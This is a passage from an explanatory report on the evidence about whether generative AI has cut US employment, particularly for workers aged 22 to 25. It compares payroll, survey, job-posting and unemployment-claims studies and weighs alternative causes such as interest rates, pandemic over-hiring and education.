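estimated effect = change in exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

Suppose employment falls from 100,000 to 96,000 in occupations exposed to AI and rises from 100,000 to 104,000 in less exposed ones. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −4% − 4%, or −8 percentage points. Researchers can also express the gap as a relative shortfall. If exposed occupations had kept pace with less exposed ones, they would employ 104,000 people, so they are 7.7% short. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a relative shortfall of 19% for young workers.

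Neither number is a count of lost jobs. Total employment in the example is still 200,000, and the 4,000 people missing from exposed occupations may all have found work in the others. If so, the method counts each of them twice, as a loss in the exposed group and a gain in the comparison group.

The method isolates the effect of AI only if employment in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Researchers can't test this "parallel trends" assumption directly, so they check whether the groups moved together before the chosen date. They didn't in 2020, when unemployment rose much more among less exposed workers because more of them worked in person, according to Anthropic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found some divergence before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Brookings adds that exposed occupations may differ in how much employers over-hired, how easily people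 can work remotely, and how much they depend on immigrant workers or are hurt by tariffs. Some economists dispute the choice of November 2022, arguing that the decline in exposed jobs began earlier, when interest rates rose.

Firm-by-month controls remove changes that affect a whole company. With these controls, researchers compare exposed and less exposed staff only within the same firm in the same month. Suppose a software company cuts all its staff by 10% while a retail chain expands by 5%:

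| | Exposed staff | Less exposed staff |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | 800 → 720 (−10%) | 200 → 180 (−10%) |
| Retail chain | 200 → 210 (+5%) | 800 → 840 (+5%) |
| Both firms together | 1,000 → 930 (−7%) | 1,000 → 1,020 (+2%) |

Neither firm treated its exposed staff any differently, but a simple comparison gives an effect of −9 percentage points because most exposed staff worked at the firm that was shrinking. With firm-by-month controls, the estimated effect is zero.

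These controls don't help if something other than AI affects exposed occupations in every firm, such as expensive borrowing that makes companies postpone software projects. They can also hide some of AI's effect. If the software company shrank because it lost customers to a rival that used AI, the controls would leave those job cuts out of the estimate. For young workers, using data up to July 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a shortfall of 13% with firm-level controls and 15% without. They now give more emphasis to the figure without controls because it requires no modelling choices.

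### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't

A newer method compares firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. It relies on employers' actual use of AI, so researchers don't have to assume that firms are using AI in the occupations it could affect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the approach promising but point to four problems that Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) discuss.

Comparing jobs at firms that adopt AI with jobs at firms that don't can be misleading, because firms don't adopt AI at random. A growing company may buy it to keep up with orders, and growth that was already happening would then look like an effect of AI. A struggling company may buy it to cut costs, and AI's effect on jobs would then look worse than it is.

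Adoption is also hard to measure. One firm may report using AI because three employees tried a chatbot, while another reports none although half its staff use one privately. If such errors are common and unrelated to hiring, they mix adopters with non-adopters and push the estimated effect of AI towards zero.

Firms can change their hiring before they adopt AI. A company that expects to install AI agents next year may stop hiring juniors this year. Researchers compare hiring after adoption with hiring before it, so they underestimate AI's effect when hiring has already fallen in anticipation.

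The last problem is that one firm's use of AI affects other firms. Suppose a company uses AI to cut its prices and hires 10 more people to serve its new customers, while a rival that doesn't use AI loses those customers and lets 30 people go. Comparing the two would suggest that AI creates jobs, even though together they employ 20 fewer people.

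## Where has employment fallen, and for whom?

US employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has risen since OpenAI released ChatGPT. But employment of the youngest workers in those occupations has fallen at the firms in the largest payroll study. Most researchers agree that total employment has held up, but they disagree about how far young workers have fallen behind and whether the firms that use AI are responsible.

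### Total employment and unemployment

Brynjolfsson and colleagues track a fixed set of US firms through ADP's payroll records. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which use a similar sample, show that employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth and by 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

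Each fifth contains the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies. The most exposed fifth, which includes accountants, customer service representatives, software developers and information security analysts, accounts for 38.3% of workers in the sample. The least exposed fifth, which includes plumbers and hotel cleaners, accounts for only 6.4%. If AI had eliminated a large share of exposed jobs at these firms, the loss would therefore be visible in total employment.

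Unemployment shows a similar pattern. According to the SIEPR brief, the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The brief cites Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), the Anthropic study that introduced observed exposure, for the same conclusion, though that study's test would miss any difference smaller than about one percentage point.

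The Budget Lab at Yale University used the same government household survey and found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment. A follow-up study that adjusted for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations found the same. Brookings reports that the mix of occupations in the US economy has changed about as fast over the past three years as it did after computers went commercial in 1984 and the internet did in 1996. It also finds that the pace hasn't picked up since ChatGPT's release. By contrast, Johnston and Makridis (2026), whose data run to 2024, found that employment grew more in sectors with more exposure to AI.

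### The 19% shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25

Young workers at the payroll firms had very different experiences depending on their occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the two most exposed fifths of occupations in one group and the other three fifths in another:

| Workers aged 22–25 | Share of the age group, November 2022 | Change in employment to June 2026 | Effect on the age group's total |
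|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57% | −11% | −6.3 points |
| Three least exposed fifths | 43% | +10% | +4.3 points |
| All | 100% | −2% | −2.0 points |

Employment in the exposed group stands at 0.89 times its starting level. If it had kept pace with the other group, it would stand at 1.10 times that level, so the relative shortfall is 1 − 0.89/1.10, or 19%. About 11% of the exposed group's jobs disappeared, and the rest of the shortfall is growth that the group missed.

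The number of people involved is modest. The Stanford lab's sample had 4.6 million workers in November 2022, of whom 7.4% were aged 22 to 25. If 57% of those young workers were in exposed occupations, they numbered about 194,000. That number has since fallen by about 21,000, and is about 41,000 lower than if it had kept pace. Even the larger figure is 0.9% of all workers in the sample. A study of total employment could easily miss it, so finding no overall effect is compatible with finding a large gap among the young.

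The gap in employment growth between the occupations most and least exposed to AI shrinks quickly with age. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment grew 18 or 19 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, depending on which set of firms the researchers used. For ages 26 to 30, the difference was 5 or 7 points, and only the larger estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

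### Why earlier versions gave 13% and 16%

The first version of the paper reported a 13% decline, using data to July 2025, and a later version reported 16%, using data to September 2025. Both figures came from regressions with firm-by-month controls, which the 19% figure doesn't have. Reading 13, 16 and 19 as one series overstates how fast the gap has grown, because on the current measure it was already 15% in July 2025 and widened by four points in eleven months.

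The estimated decline with controls has become smaller for the most exposed fifth. Since the first version, the researchers have improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and have filled in many missing titles. Under the first version's sample rules, the new data give a decline of 5.3 log points for this group (for small changes, a log point is close to 1%), compared with 11.7 before, and the new result could easily be chance. The estimated decline for the second most exposed fifth is 12.8 log points, compared with 10.5 before. Looser sample rules give declines of 6.8 for the most exposed fifth and 11.3 for the next, and neither looks like chance.

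The simpler measure is easier to understand and check, but it also means the headline result no longer relies on the estimates that depend most on how the researchers process the data. The simpler measure is somewhat sensitive to processing too. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% with the missing job titles filled in and by 8% without. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize the revision and say that the weaker estimates raise legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused and how well it applies to the wider economy.

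### Fewer hires, not more departures

If a group of 1,000 young workers gains 400 hires and loses 380 workers in a year, it grows by 2%. If hires drop to 300 and departures to 340, it shrinks by 4%, even though fewer people left.

Hiring explains the employment gap between young workers in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated hiring and departure rates by counting everyone who joined or left a firm over twelve months and dividing by the group's size a year earlier. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, the drop in the departure rate was as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, or larger, which is the opposite of what a wave of dismissals would produce. The hiring rates of the two groups, however, drew apart after 2022.

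A general slowdown in hiring could explain some of this even without AI. Exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and employment in this age group depends heavily on new hiring. The researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation, because they find a similar gap in occupations that don't usually require a degree and another among workers aged 18 to 21, although the figures for that group are more volatile.

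### Which occupations and workers

Software developers and customer service representatives are the best-known cases. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, updated in October 2026, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen a lot since November 2022. It has fallen modestly for the next-youngest groups and risen for older developers. The pattern is nearly the same for customer service representatives, whose employment has fallen up to age 30 and risen above it. Among stock clerks, who have little exposure to AI, employment trends differ little by age. Among home health aides, employment has grown most for the youngest workers.

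The overall result holds without software jobs. Among young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths is 19.3 percentage points with computer occupations and 19.0 without them. Without technology firms, it is 16.6 points.

How people use AI in an occupation seems to matter more for employment than how much they use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regressed employment growth on the Anthropic Economic Index's measures of automating, complementary and total use of Claude together. For workers aged 22 to 25, a one-standard-deviation increase in automating use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The other two measures had no clear relationship with employment in this age group. The link with automating use weakened steadily with age and disappeared for workers over 50. For workers over 40, more complementary use was associated with slightly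 faster growth, about 2 points for those aged 41 to 49.

This fits the theory that AI hurts beginners by doing their tasks, and it is hard to explain by a cause that affects all office work. But the measure of complementary use is crude. Occupations in the lowest fifth by complementary share account for an average of only 0.01% of Claude conversations each, so their shares rest on very little data. In the March 2025 release of the index, which the study uses for its main results, general maintenance workers rank among the most complementary occupations, alongside chief executives. That release also came more than two years into the period, and people may use AI differently in occupations where employers had already cut junior hiring.

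The researchers also had an OpenAI model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much codified and how much tacit knowledge each job requires. As Ide's theory predicts, young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. However, jobs that require codified knowledge also tend to require a degree, and the result for young workers is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for that.

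The Stanford Digital Economy Lab estimates that 43.8% of women work in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 32.4% of men. Since November 2022, employment in that fifth has fallen by 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% a year for young men. Young women have also done worse in the least exposed fifth, where their employment grew by 1.3% a year, compared with 2.7% for young men. The lab therefore attributes most of the AI-related difference to the jobs that women hold, rather than to AI affecting women more within the same jobs.

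Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, relative to the size of the workforce, and by the least in the states that use it least. This is some evidence that the declines are linked to actual AI use, but states that use AI heavily may differ in other ways, such as how much they depend on technology companies.

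### Pay has barely changed

So far, any fall in demand for junior workers has mostly not lowered their pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay growth between occupations more and less exposed to AI, at any age.

Because average pay rises when a firm stops hiring juniors, the researchers also looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Real pay for those who stayed grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young hires was not clearly related to exposure.

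Pay may have changed little because AI is taking over both easy and expert tasks, which in Autor and Thompson's framework has opposite effects on pay. Or employers may be slow to change pay. The payroll records also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI, so they could miss some changes in pay.

### Why national surveys show a smaller gap

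The payroll sample overrepresents manufacturers and wholesalers, underrepresents shops, hotels and restaurants, and includes very few firms with fewer than ten employees. Total employment in the sample grew by 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026, compared with 3.1% for official US payroll employment. This may be partly because the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period. When the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample, its total employment fell by 3.7%, partly because ADP gains and loses clients.

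The government's monthly household survey includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a typical month, and its estimates for such groups often swing by 20% from one month to the next. The American Community Survey, a much larger annual Census Bureau survey, is a better comparison, but its data end in 2024.

From 2022 to 2024, employment of young workers in the payroll sample grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. In the annual survey the gap was 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Limiting the survey to full-time civilian employees, as the payroll sample does, hardly changes this. Most of the disagreement comes from one part of the economy:

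| Sector | Share of young workers: payroll sample | Share of young workers: annual survey | Exposure gap: payroll sample | Exposure gap: annual survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 34% | 22% | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Manufacturing and other goods production | 23% | 20% | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 18% | 21% | −10.9 | −4.9 |
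| Education, health and public administration | 16% | 24% | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | 10% | 14% | −8.0 | −1.5 |

The payroll data and the survey agree closely on professional, information and financial services. Many graduates in computing, business and law hope to work in this sector, so the payroll figures are probably a reasonable guide for them. The payroll sample overrepresents the sector, but that explains only a little of the overall difference between the two sources. Giving the payroll sample the survey's mix of sectors would shrink its gap from about 13 points to roughly 11.

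In education, health and public administration, young workers' employment in the least exposed occupations fell by 12% in the annual survey but rose by 15% in the payroll sample. Part of the difference comes from how the Census Bureau calculates national totals from the survey. It gives each respondent a weight, which is the number of people they represent, and it revised its weighting method for 2024. The revision mostly affected people who aren't the head of their household, and young workers in the least exposed occupations are more likely to be among them. Their average weight fell, which lowered their estimated employment even though the number of them who answered the survey rose by 5%.

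Leaving the survey unweighted raises its overall gap from 2.2 points to 4.7, still far below 13.2. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap seems specific to their sample, though its direction agrees with other sources. They say some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at firms outside the sample. In that case, the fall would be real at the payroll firms but much smaller nationwide.

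Administrative records, which governments collect from nearly all employers, avoid most of the problems of surveys and private samples. Lee Tucker (2026), of the Census Bureau, used such records for the United States. They describe industries rather than occupations, so Tucker compared industries more and less exposed to AI within each state. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that early-career hiring fell in the more exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, although in Tucker's adjusted figures some of the trend may have started earlier. The raw patterns match those in the payroll study, so the fall among young workers is unlikely to be limited to ADP's clients.

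### Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

If AI is reducing junior hiring, it should fall most at firms that use AI. Three studies have tested this and reached different answers.

The most optimistic finding comes from the economics team at Ramp, a company that manages business spending. SIEPR reports that employment at firms that bought AI tools grew by 10% in the two years after adoption, mainly at the firms that spent most per employee. But Ramp's customers skew towards technology firms, and growing firms may be more likely to buy AI in the first place. The result also covers only total employment, so it doesn't show whether these firms hired juniors.

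*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) looks at junior workers directly, combining LinkedIn profiles with job postings to follow about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7% of the firms and about 16% of the jobs.

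Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed parallel trends at firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than at the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. A second test, which compared junior and senior staff within the same firm to remove company-wide effects, also found a relative drop of about 9% for juniors. Among juniors at adopting firms, those in occupations highly exposed to AI did about 7% worse than those in less exposed ones.

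As in the payroll study, junior employment fell because adopting firms hired far fewer juniors. Departures fell slightly and promotions rose slightly. The firms also removed tasks that AI could do from their advertisements for junior jobs, but juniors didn't take over senior tasks in their place. Employment fell most for juniors from mid-ranking universities and less for those from the most and least prestigious ones.

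Junior employment began to fall in early 2023, however, when few firms could have automated much with the AI available. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest, but can't test with their data, that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to take over junior work soon. If those expectations were too optimistic, some of the hiring could come back. The early fall could also mean that something other than AI caused it.

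The best evidence against an effect comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support specialists and accountants, in late 2023 and again in late 2024. They invited 115,000 people each time, and 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the second survey. The second survey covered all chatbots rather than only ChatGPT and asked what employers were doing to promote them. They then linked the answers to official records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

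Using chatbots had an average effect close to zero on workers' earnings and hours, compared with similar workers who didn't use them, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects above 1% and put the average time saved at 3% of working hours. The results hold even for daily users and for people whose employers had invested in AI. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to noticeably change the average.

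The Danish records show early-career employment falling in exposed occupations, as in the United States. But the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots than at those that didn't. Hiring, departures and the mix of new recruits didn't differ either, including for young workers. If AI were replacing junior workers at the firms that use it, the two groups of workplaces should have differed.

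Two features of the Danish study may have hidden an effect. About 40% of workers at workplaces that did nothing to promote AI had used a chatbot at work anyway, so the comparison group was partly using AI too. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a much smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI, which is what Hosseini and Lichtinger measured. The larger step might well reduce a firm's need for juniors even if handing out chatbot accounts doesn't, though firms that take it may also have had other reasons to stop hiring juniors. Danish labour law probably isn't the explanation, because hiring and firing cost employers about as little there as in the United States.

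The Danish records stop in December 2024 and the US profiles in early 2025, so both studies mostly measure the effects of chatbots. The ADP payroll data run a year and a half longer, and the employment shortfall among young workers grew over that period. But the data don't identify firms, so the researchers can't check which firms had adopted AI.

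## Is AI the cause, or are interest rates and earlier over-hiring?

Demand for workers in AI-exposed occupations began to fall in the spring of 2022, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve had just started raising interest rates, and technology companies were ending a pandemic hiring boom. Some economists think these events explain most of what has happened to young workers in exposed occupations. The Stanford team that measured the 19% shortfall accepts that other factors contributed to the early decline, but argues that they don't easily explain why the gap kept growing.

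### Job postings fell as interest rates rose

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) analysed 238 million US job postings from September 2019 to August 2025. Postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. The Federal Reserve's rate increases, the steepest in four decades, began in March 2022. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so companies postpone projects and hire less. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth, are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, sectors that Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

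Companies also had little chance to replace anyone with AI so early. By June 2023, almost half of the decline that the Stanford team found among young software developers and customer service workers had happened. OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with privacy and security assurances for companies, until August 2023. At the end of that year, fewer than 10% of large US firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

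A general hiring slowdown can look as if it affects only young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year, it has no 22-year-olds left, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them.

The shortfall from a one-year hiring freeze doesn't keep growing, however. If hiring then returned to normal, the missing workers would have been 23, then 24, then 25, and the shortfall would stay at a quarter until it disappeared in the year they would have turned 26. In the payroll data, the shortfall was still widening in 2026. A brief freeze in 2022 can't explain that, so something must have kept junior hiring weak in exposed occupations.

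Postings for junior and senior jobs in those occupations fell roughly in parallel, and junior postings steadied sooner. This does not fit well with the theory that AI mainly replaces beginners. Both economists work for Google, which sells AI and would benefit from their conclusion. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found similar results on timing and seniority using a different exposure score.

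### What unemployment claims show

Frank and colleagues looked for the same early start in government records. Every month, US states report how many people claimed unemployment insurance in a particular week and which of 22 broad occupation groups they last worked in. The researchers multiply the weekly count by four to approximate a month and turn it into a rate, which they call unemployment risk:

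unemployment risk = 4 × claimants ÷ (4 × claimants + people employed)

If a state has 100,000 people employed in computing and 1,000 claimants from computing jobs in the survey week, the risk is 4,000 ÷ 104,000, or 3.8%.

Each group's AI exposure score is the average for its occupations, ranging from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computing. More exposed groups normally have a lower risk of unemployment. This advantage grew during the pandemic, began to shrink in early 2022, and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025.

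| Occupation group | Risk, 2015–19 | Risk, 2022 | Risk, 2023–25 | Change since 2022 | Change since 2015–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 3.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% | +87% | +19% |
| Office and administrative support | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% | +22% | −3% |
| Business and financial operations | 3.1% | 1.9% | 2.7% | +39% | −15% |
| Construction | 11.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% | +5% | −25% |

The 87% rise in risk in computing is weaker evidence of an AI effect than it looks, because it is measured from 2022, an unusually good year. Compared with the years before the pandemic, risk in computing is up 19%, and risk in the other two exposed groups has fallen, though by less than in construction.

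Averages over several years can't show when the rise in risk began. A statistical test for turning points in the monthly figures found one in April 2022 at every level of exposure to AI. It found another in spring 2023 only among the more exposed groups, whose risk flattened or fell after that.

### Why the ChatGPT effect vanishes

Frank and colleagues also tested whether exposure mattered more after ChatGPT's release. In one version of their model, unemployment risk in a fully exposed occupation rose by about 82% after the release, relative to an unexposed one.

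That version assumes that interest rates affect all occupations equally. When the researchers added an interaction between exposure and the interest rate, which lets rates affect exposed occupations more than others, the ChatGPT effect became slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a simpler model without ChatGPT, risk in a fully exposed occupation is 66% lower than in an unexposed one when the interest rate is zero, but only 19% lower when it is 5%. Rising rates could therefore account for most of the advantage that exposed occupations lost.

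The effect vanishes because the months after ChatGPT's release and the months of high interest rates are almost the same. The Federal Reserve's main rate was above 3% in only two months before the release. If a model includes only one of these variables, its estimate for that variable also picks up everything else that changed at about that time. If it includes both, it can separate their effects only by using the few months in which they differ, so its estimates are fragile.

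Frank and colleagues' main point is that simply comparing AI-exposed jobs before and after November 2022 can't separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates. But some of the effect attributed to interest rates could also be due to AI, and the researchers say they don't treat their interest-rate estimates as causal.

### Graduates who missed out before ChatGPT

Because unemployment claims leave out most new graduates, Frank and colleagues also used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They compared each graduating class's share of all new jobs started by graduates with its share of those in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI. For example, if the class of 2022 started 10% of all these jobs in a month but only 9% of those in the most exposed occupations, it was 10% under-represented in those occupations.

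The graduating classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly identical paths. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse in jobs highly exposed to AI, but not in the least exposed jobs. Their shortfall began months before ChatGPT's release and didn't change sharply afterwards. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, and that pattern was, if anything, clearer than the one by exposure. This looks more like a poor market for graduates in general than a problem specific to jobs AI can do.

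One apparent effect of AI came from the way the researchers counted. Graduates who went into AI-exposed jobs had always found them faster than their classmates found other jobs, until the classes of 2023 and 2024, who took longer. But the data stop in December 2024, so the researchers had less time to observe the later classes. When they counted only jobs that started within 12 months of graduation, the class of 2023 again found exposed jobs faster.

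### The gap kept widening after rates peaked

The Stanford team replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used estimates of how strongly interest rates affect employment in each occupation. Occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI.

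The estimates come from a 2020 paper by Zens, Böck and Zörner. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same paper for nearly the opposite conclusion, that rate increases hit workers with easily automated tasks hardest. In 2020, "easily automated" probably meant routine work, which isn't the same as work that a language model can do. But the estimates are also weak support for the Stanford reply, because they use interest-rate changes from before 2020 and mostly reflect effects on industries that produce goods. They may therefore miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies and banks.

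In the February note, the researchers also compared exposed and less exposed staff within the same firms and found that the decline among young workers became significant only in 2024. They concluded that factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. A 2024 start fits better with companies' slow adoption of AI, but it comes from the within-firm method, whose estimates for the most exposed fifth have since weakened.

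In their August 2026 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth:

- By mid-2020, it had risen about 13 percentage points above its 2018–19 level.
- By November 2022, it was back at about that level.
- By mid-2026, it was about 17 points below it.

The length of the decline is good evidence against a simple correction. If exposed occupations had only been losing their pandemic gains, the decline should have stopped around the end of 2022, but it continued for more than three years, including while interest rates levelled off and then fell. Hiring may recover slowly after rates fall, but that would narrow the gap or hold it steady, and the gap grew. Interest rates also don't obviously explain why young workers lost the most ground in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

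Frank and colleagues reply that if the decline had already begun, they would expect the gap to widen gradually, without a jump in November 2022.

### Over-hiring and a tax change

Software developer postings peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. Companies that had over-hired during the pandemic could stop hiring, which would hurt juniors most. In *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025), Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoffs, told Bloomberg that some industries were still correcting after the hiring boom.

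A change in US tax law may also have reduced tech employment. From 2022, companies had to deduct research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. A start-up that earned $10 million and spent $10 million on developers would previously have had no taxable profit, but under the new rule it would have had at least $8 million in the first year. Frank and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed estimate of how many jobs this eliminated.

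The payroll gap was almost as large without computer occupations or technology firms. If interest rates or earlier over-hiring explained the gap, excluding technology should have largely removed it, because both explanations apply mainly to that sector. Banks and consultancies may also have over-hired, which this test wouldn't detect, but the return to the 2018–19 level by late 2022 suggests that most of the boom had already reversed.

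### Remote work and outsourcing

Remote work could reduce junior hiring because beginners learn less when they don't sit near experienced colleagues. People can often do AI-exposed jobs from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online career profiles and job postings, found that much of the apparent link between AI exposure and junior hiring disappeared once they accounted for remote work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on payroll records and got the opposite result. Between 2019 and 2025, juniors' share of new hires fell by an additional 1.1 percentage points for each standard deviation of AI exposure. When they added remote work to the model, this rose to 1.5 points, and remote work no longer predicted a decline. The two teams used different data and defined "junior" differently, one by the seniority of the role and the other by age, so neither result is conclusive.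 AI and remote work may also be connected, since earlier research suggests that firms with remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later.

Outsourcing is another possible explanation, because employers can often send jobs that people do from home to cheaper countries. But among jobs that people have to do in person, young workers' employment also grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist. Outsourcing alone wouldn't explain that difference. This evidence is imperfect, because the classification it relies on also counts bookkeeping clerks as unable to work from home.

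### Education is the hardest alternative to rule out

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the Stanford result more than any other single adjustment. Each column of the table uses a different set of firms, those in the payroll data continuously since 2018 or since 2021:

| Adjusted for | Gap, firms in the data since 2018 | Gap, firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
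| Nothing | −18 points | −19 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −17 |
| Remote work | −15 | −19 |
| Share of graduates | −9 | −6 |
| All three | −8 | −5 |

The gaps in the last row could be due to chance, as could the 6-point gap in the row above.

Whether the estimate adjusted for education or the unadjusted one is more accurate depends on why education matters. Occupations exposed to AI employ many graduates, while graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. If something else made recent graduates less attractive to employers, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, the unadjusted estimate would overstate AI's effect. But AI may be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that degrees teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger, unadjusted estimate is closer to the truth.

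Splitting occupations by the share of workers with degrees gives some support to both views. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment fell and AI exposure made little difference, which looks like a slump for graduates. In those where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, which is harder to attribute to problems with university education.

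### Do employers hire less because they expect AI?

Hosseini and Lichtinger suggested that firms might have cut junior hiring in early 2023 because they expected AI to take over the work. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025), an experiment cited by Frank and colleagues, tested how such expectations affect employers. It surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. The advisers first estimated how much of the work in four tax occupations computers could already do. A random three-quarters of them then saw estimates from the German employment agency's research institute, which were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors.

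Most employers had guessed too low, and those who saw the official figures raised their estimates. But they didn't change their hiring or dismissal plans, and the researchers found no change in the vacancies they advertised. These employers expected higher revenue and profits, planned more training, and foresaw new tasks such as monitoring compliance and working with AI.

This is some evidence against the idea that expectations alone stopped junior hiring, but German tax firms may not be typical. A fee schedule largely fixes their prices, so they gain from automation mainly by serving more clients, and tax clerks have been scarce for years. Firms that already used AI regularly did lower both their hiring and dismissal plans.

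### Companies that blame AI for layoffs

Some companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, a practice that Fortune (2026) and others call "AI washing". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that this was happening but that AI was also displacing some workers, Fortune reported.

Figures on AI layoffs usually come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Its *Challenger Report* (2025) listed 54,694 AI-related cuts in the first 11 months of 2025. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) put the 2026 total at 112,000 by August. Employers cited AI for 38,579 of the 97,006 cuts in May, according to CME Group (2026). Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026)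 reported another increase in November.

These numbers depend on which reason a company chooses to give. The 2025 report attributed 128,255 cuts to "restructuring", which could include reorganisations around AI as well as unrelated ones. Employers blamed tariffs for fewer than 8,000 cuts that year, so many fewer than they blamed on AI that economists doubted the explanations, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives cited in Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*, 60% said they had cut staff in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using.

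AI washing, in which companies blame AI for layoffs made for other reasons, is a good reason to distrust layoff announcements. But it has little bearing on the employment shortfall among young workers, which comes from reduced hiring and so doesn't show up in layoff counts.

### An early start doesn't rule out a later effect

Interest rates and over-hiring could have cut junior hiring in 2022, and AI could then have kept it from recovering. That would explain why the decline started before ChatGPT, as the sceptics find, and continued after rates fell, as the Stanford team finds. AI can't have caused the 13-point fall between mid-2020 and November 2022, but it could have caused some or all of the 17-point fall since then.

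Frank and colleagues doubt that AI is the cause because unemployment risk in exposed occupations stopped rising after 2022, even as more people used AI. This is fair evidence against widespread dismissals but much weaker evidence about hiring, which unemployment claims don't capture. The researchers also found that risk in computing rose after ChatGPT's release in a few states, including California and Washington, and they say timing alone can't rule out AI as a cause there. California's claims records have large gaps, though.

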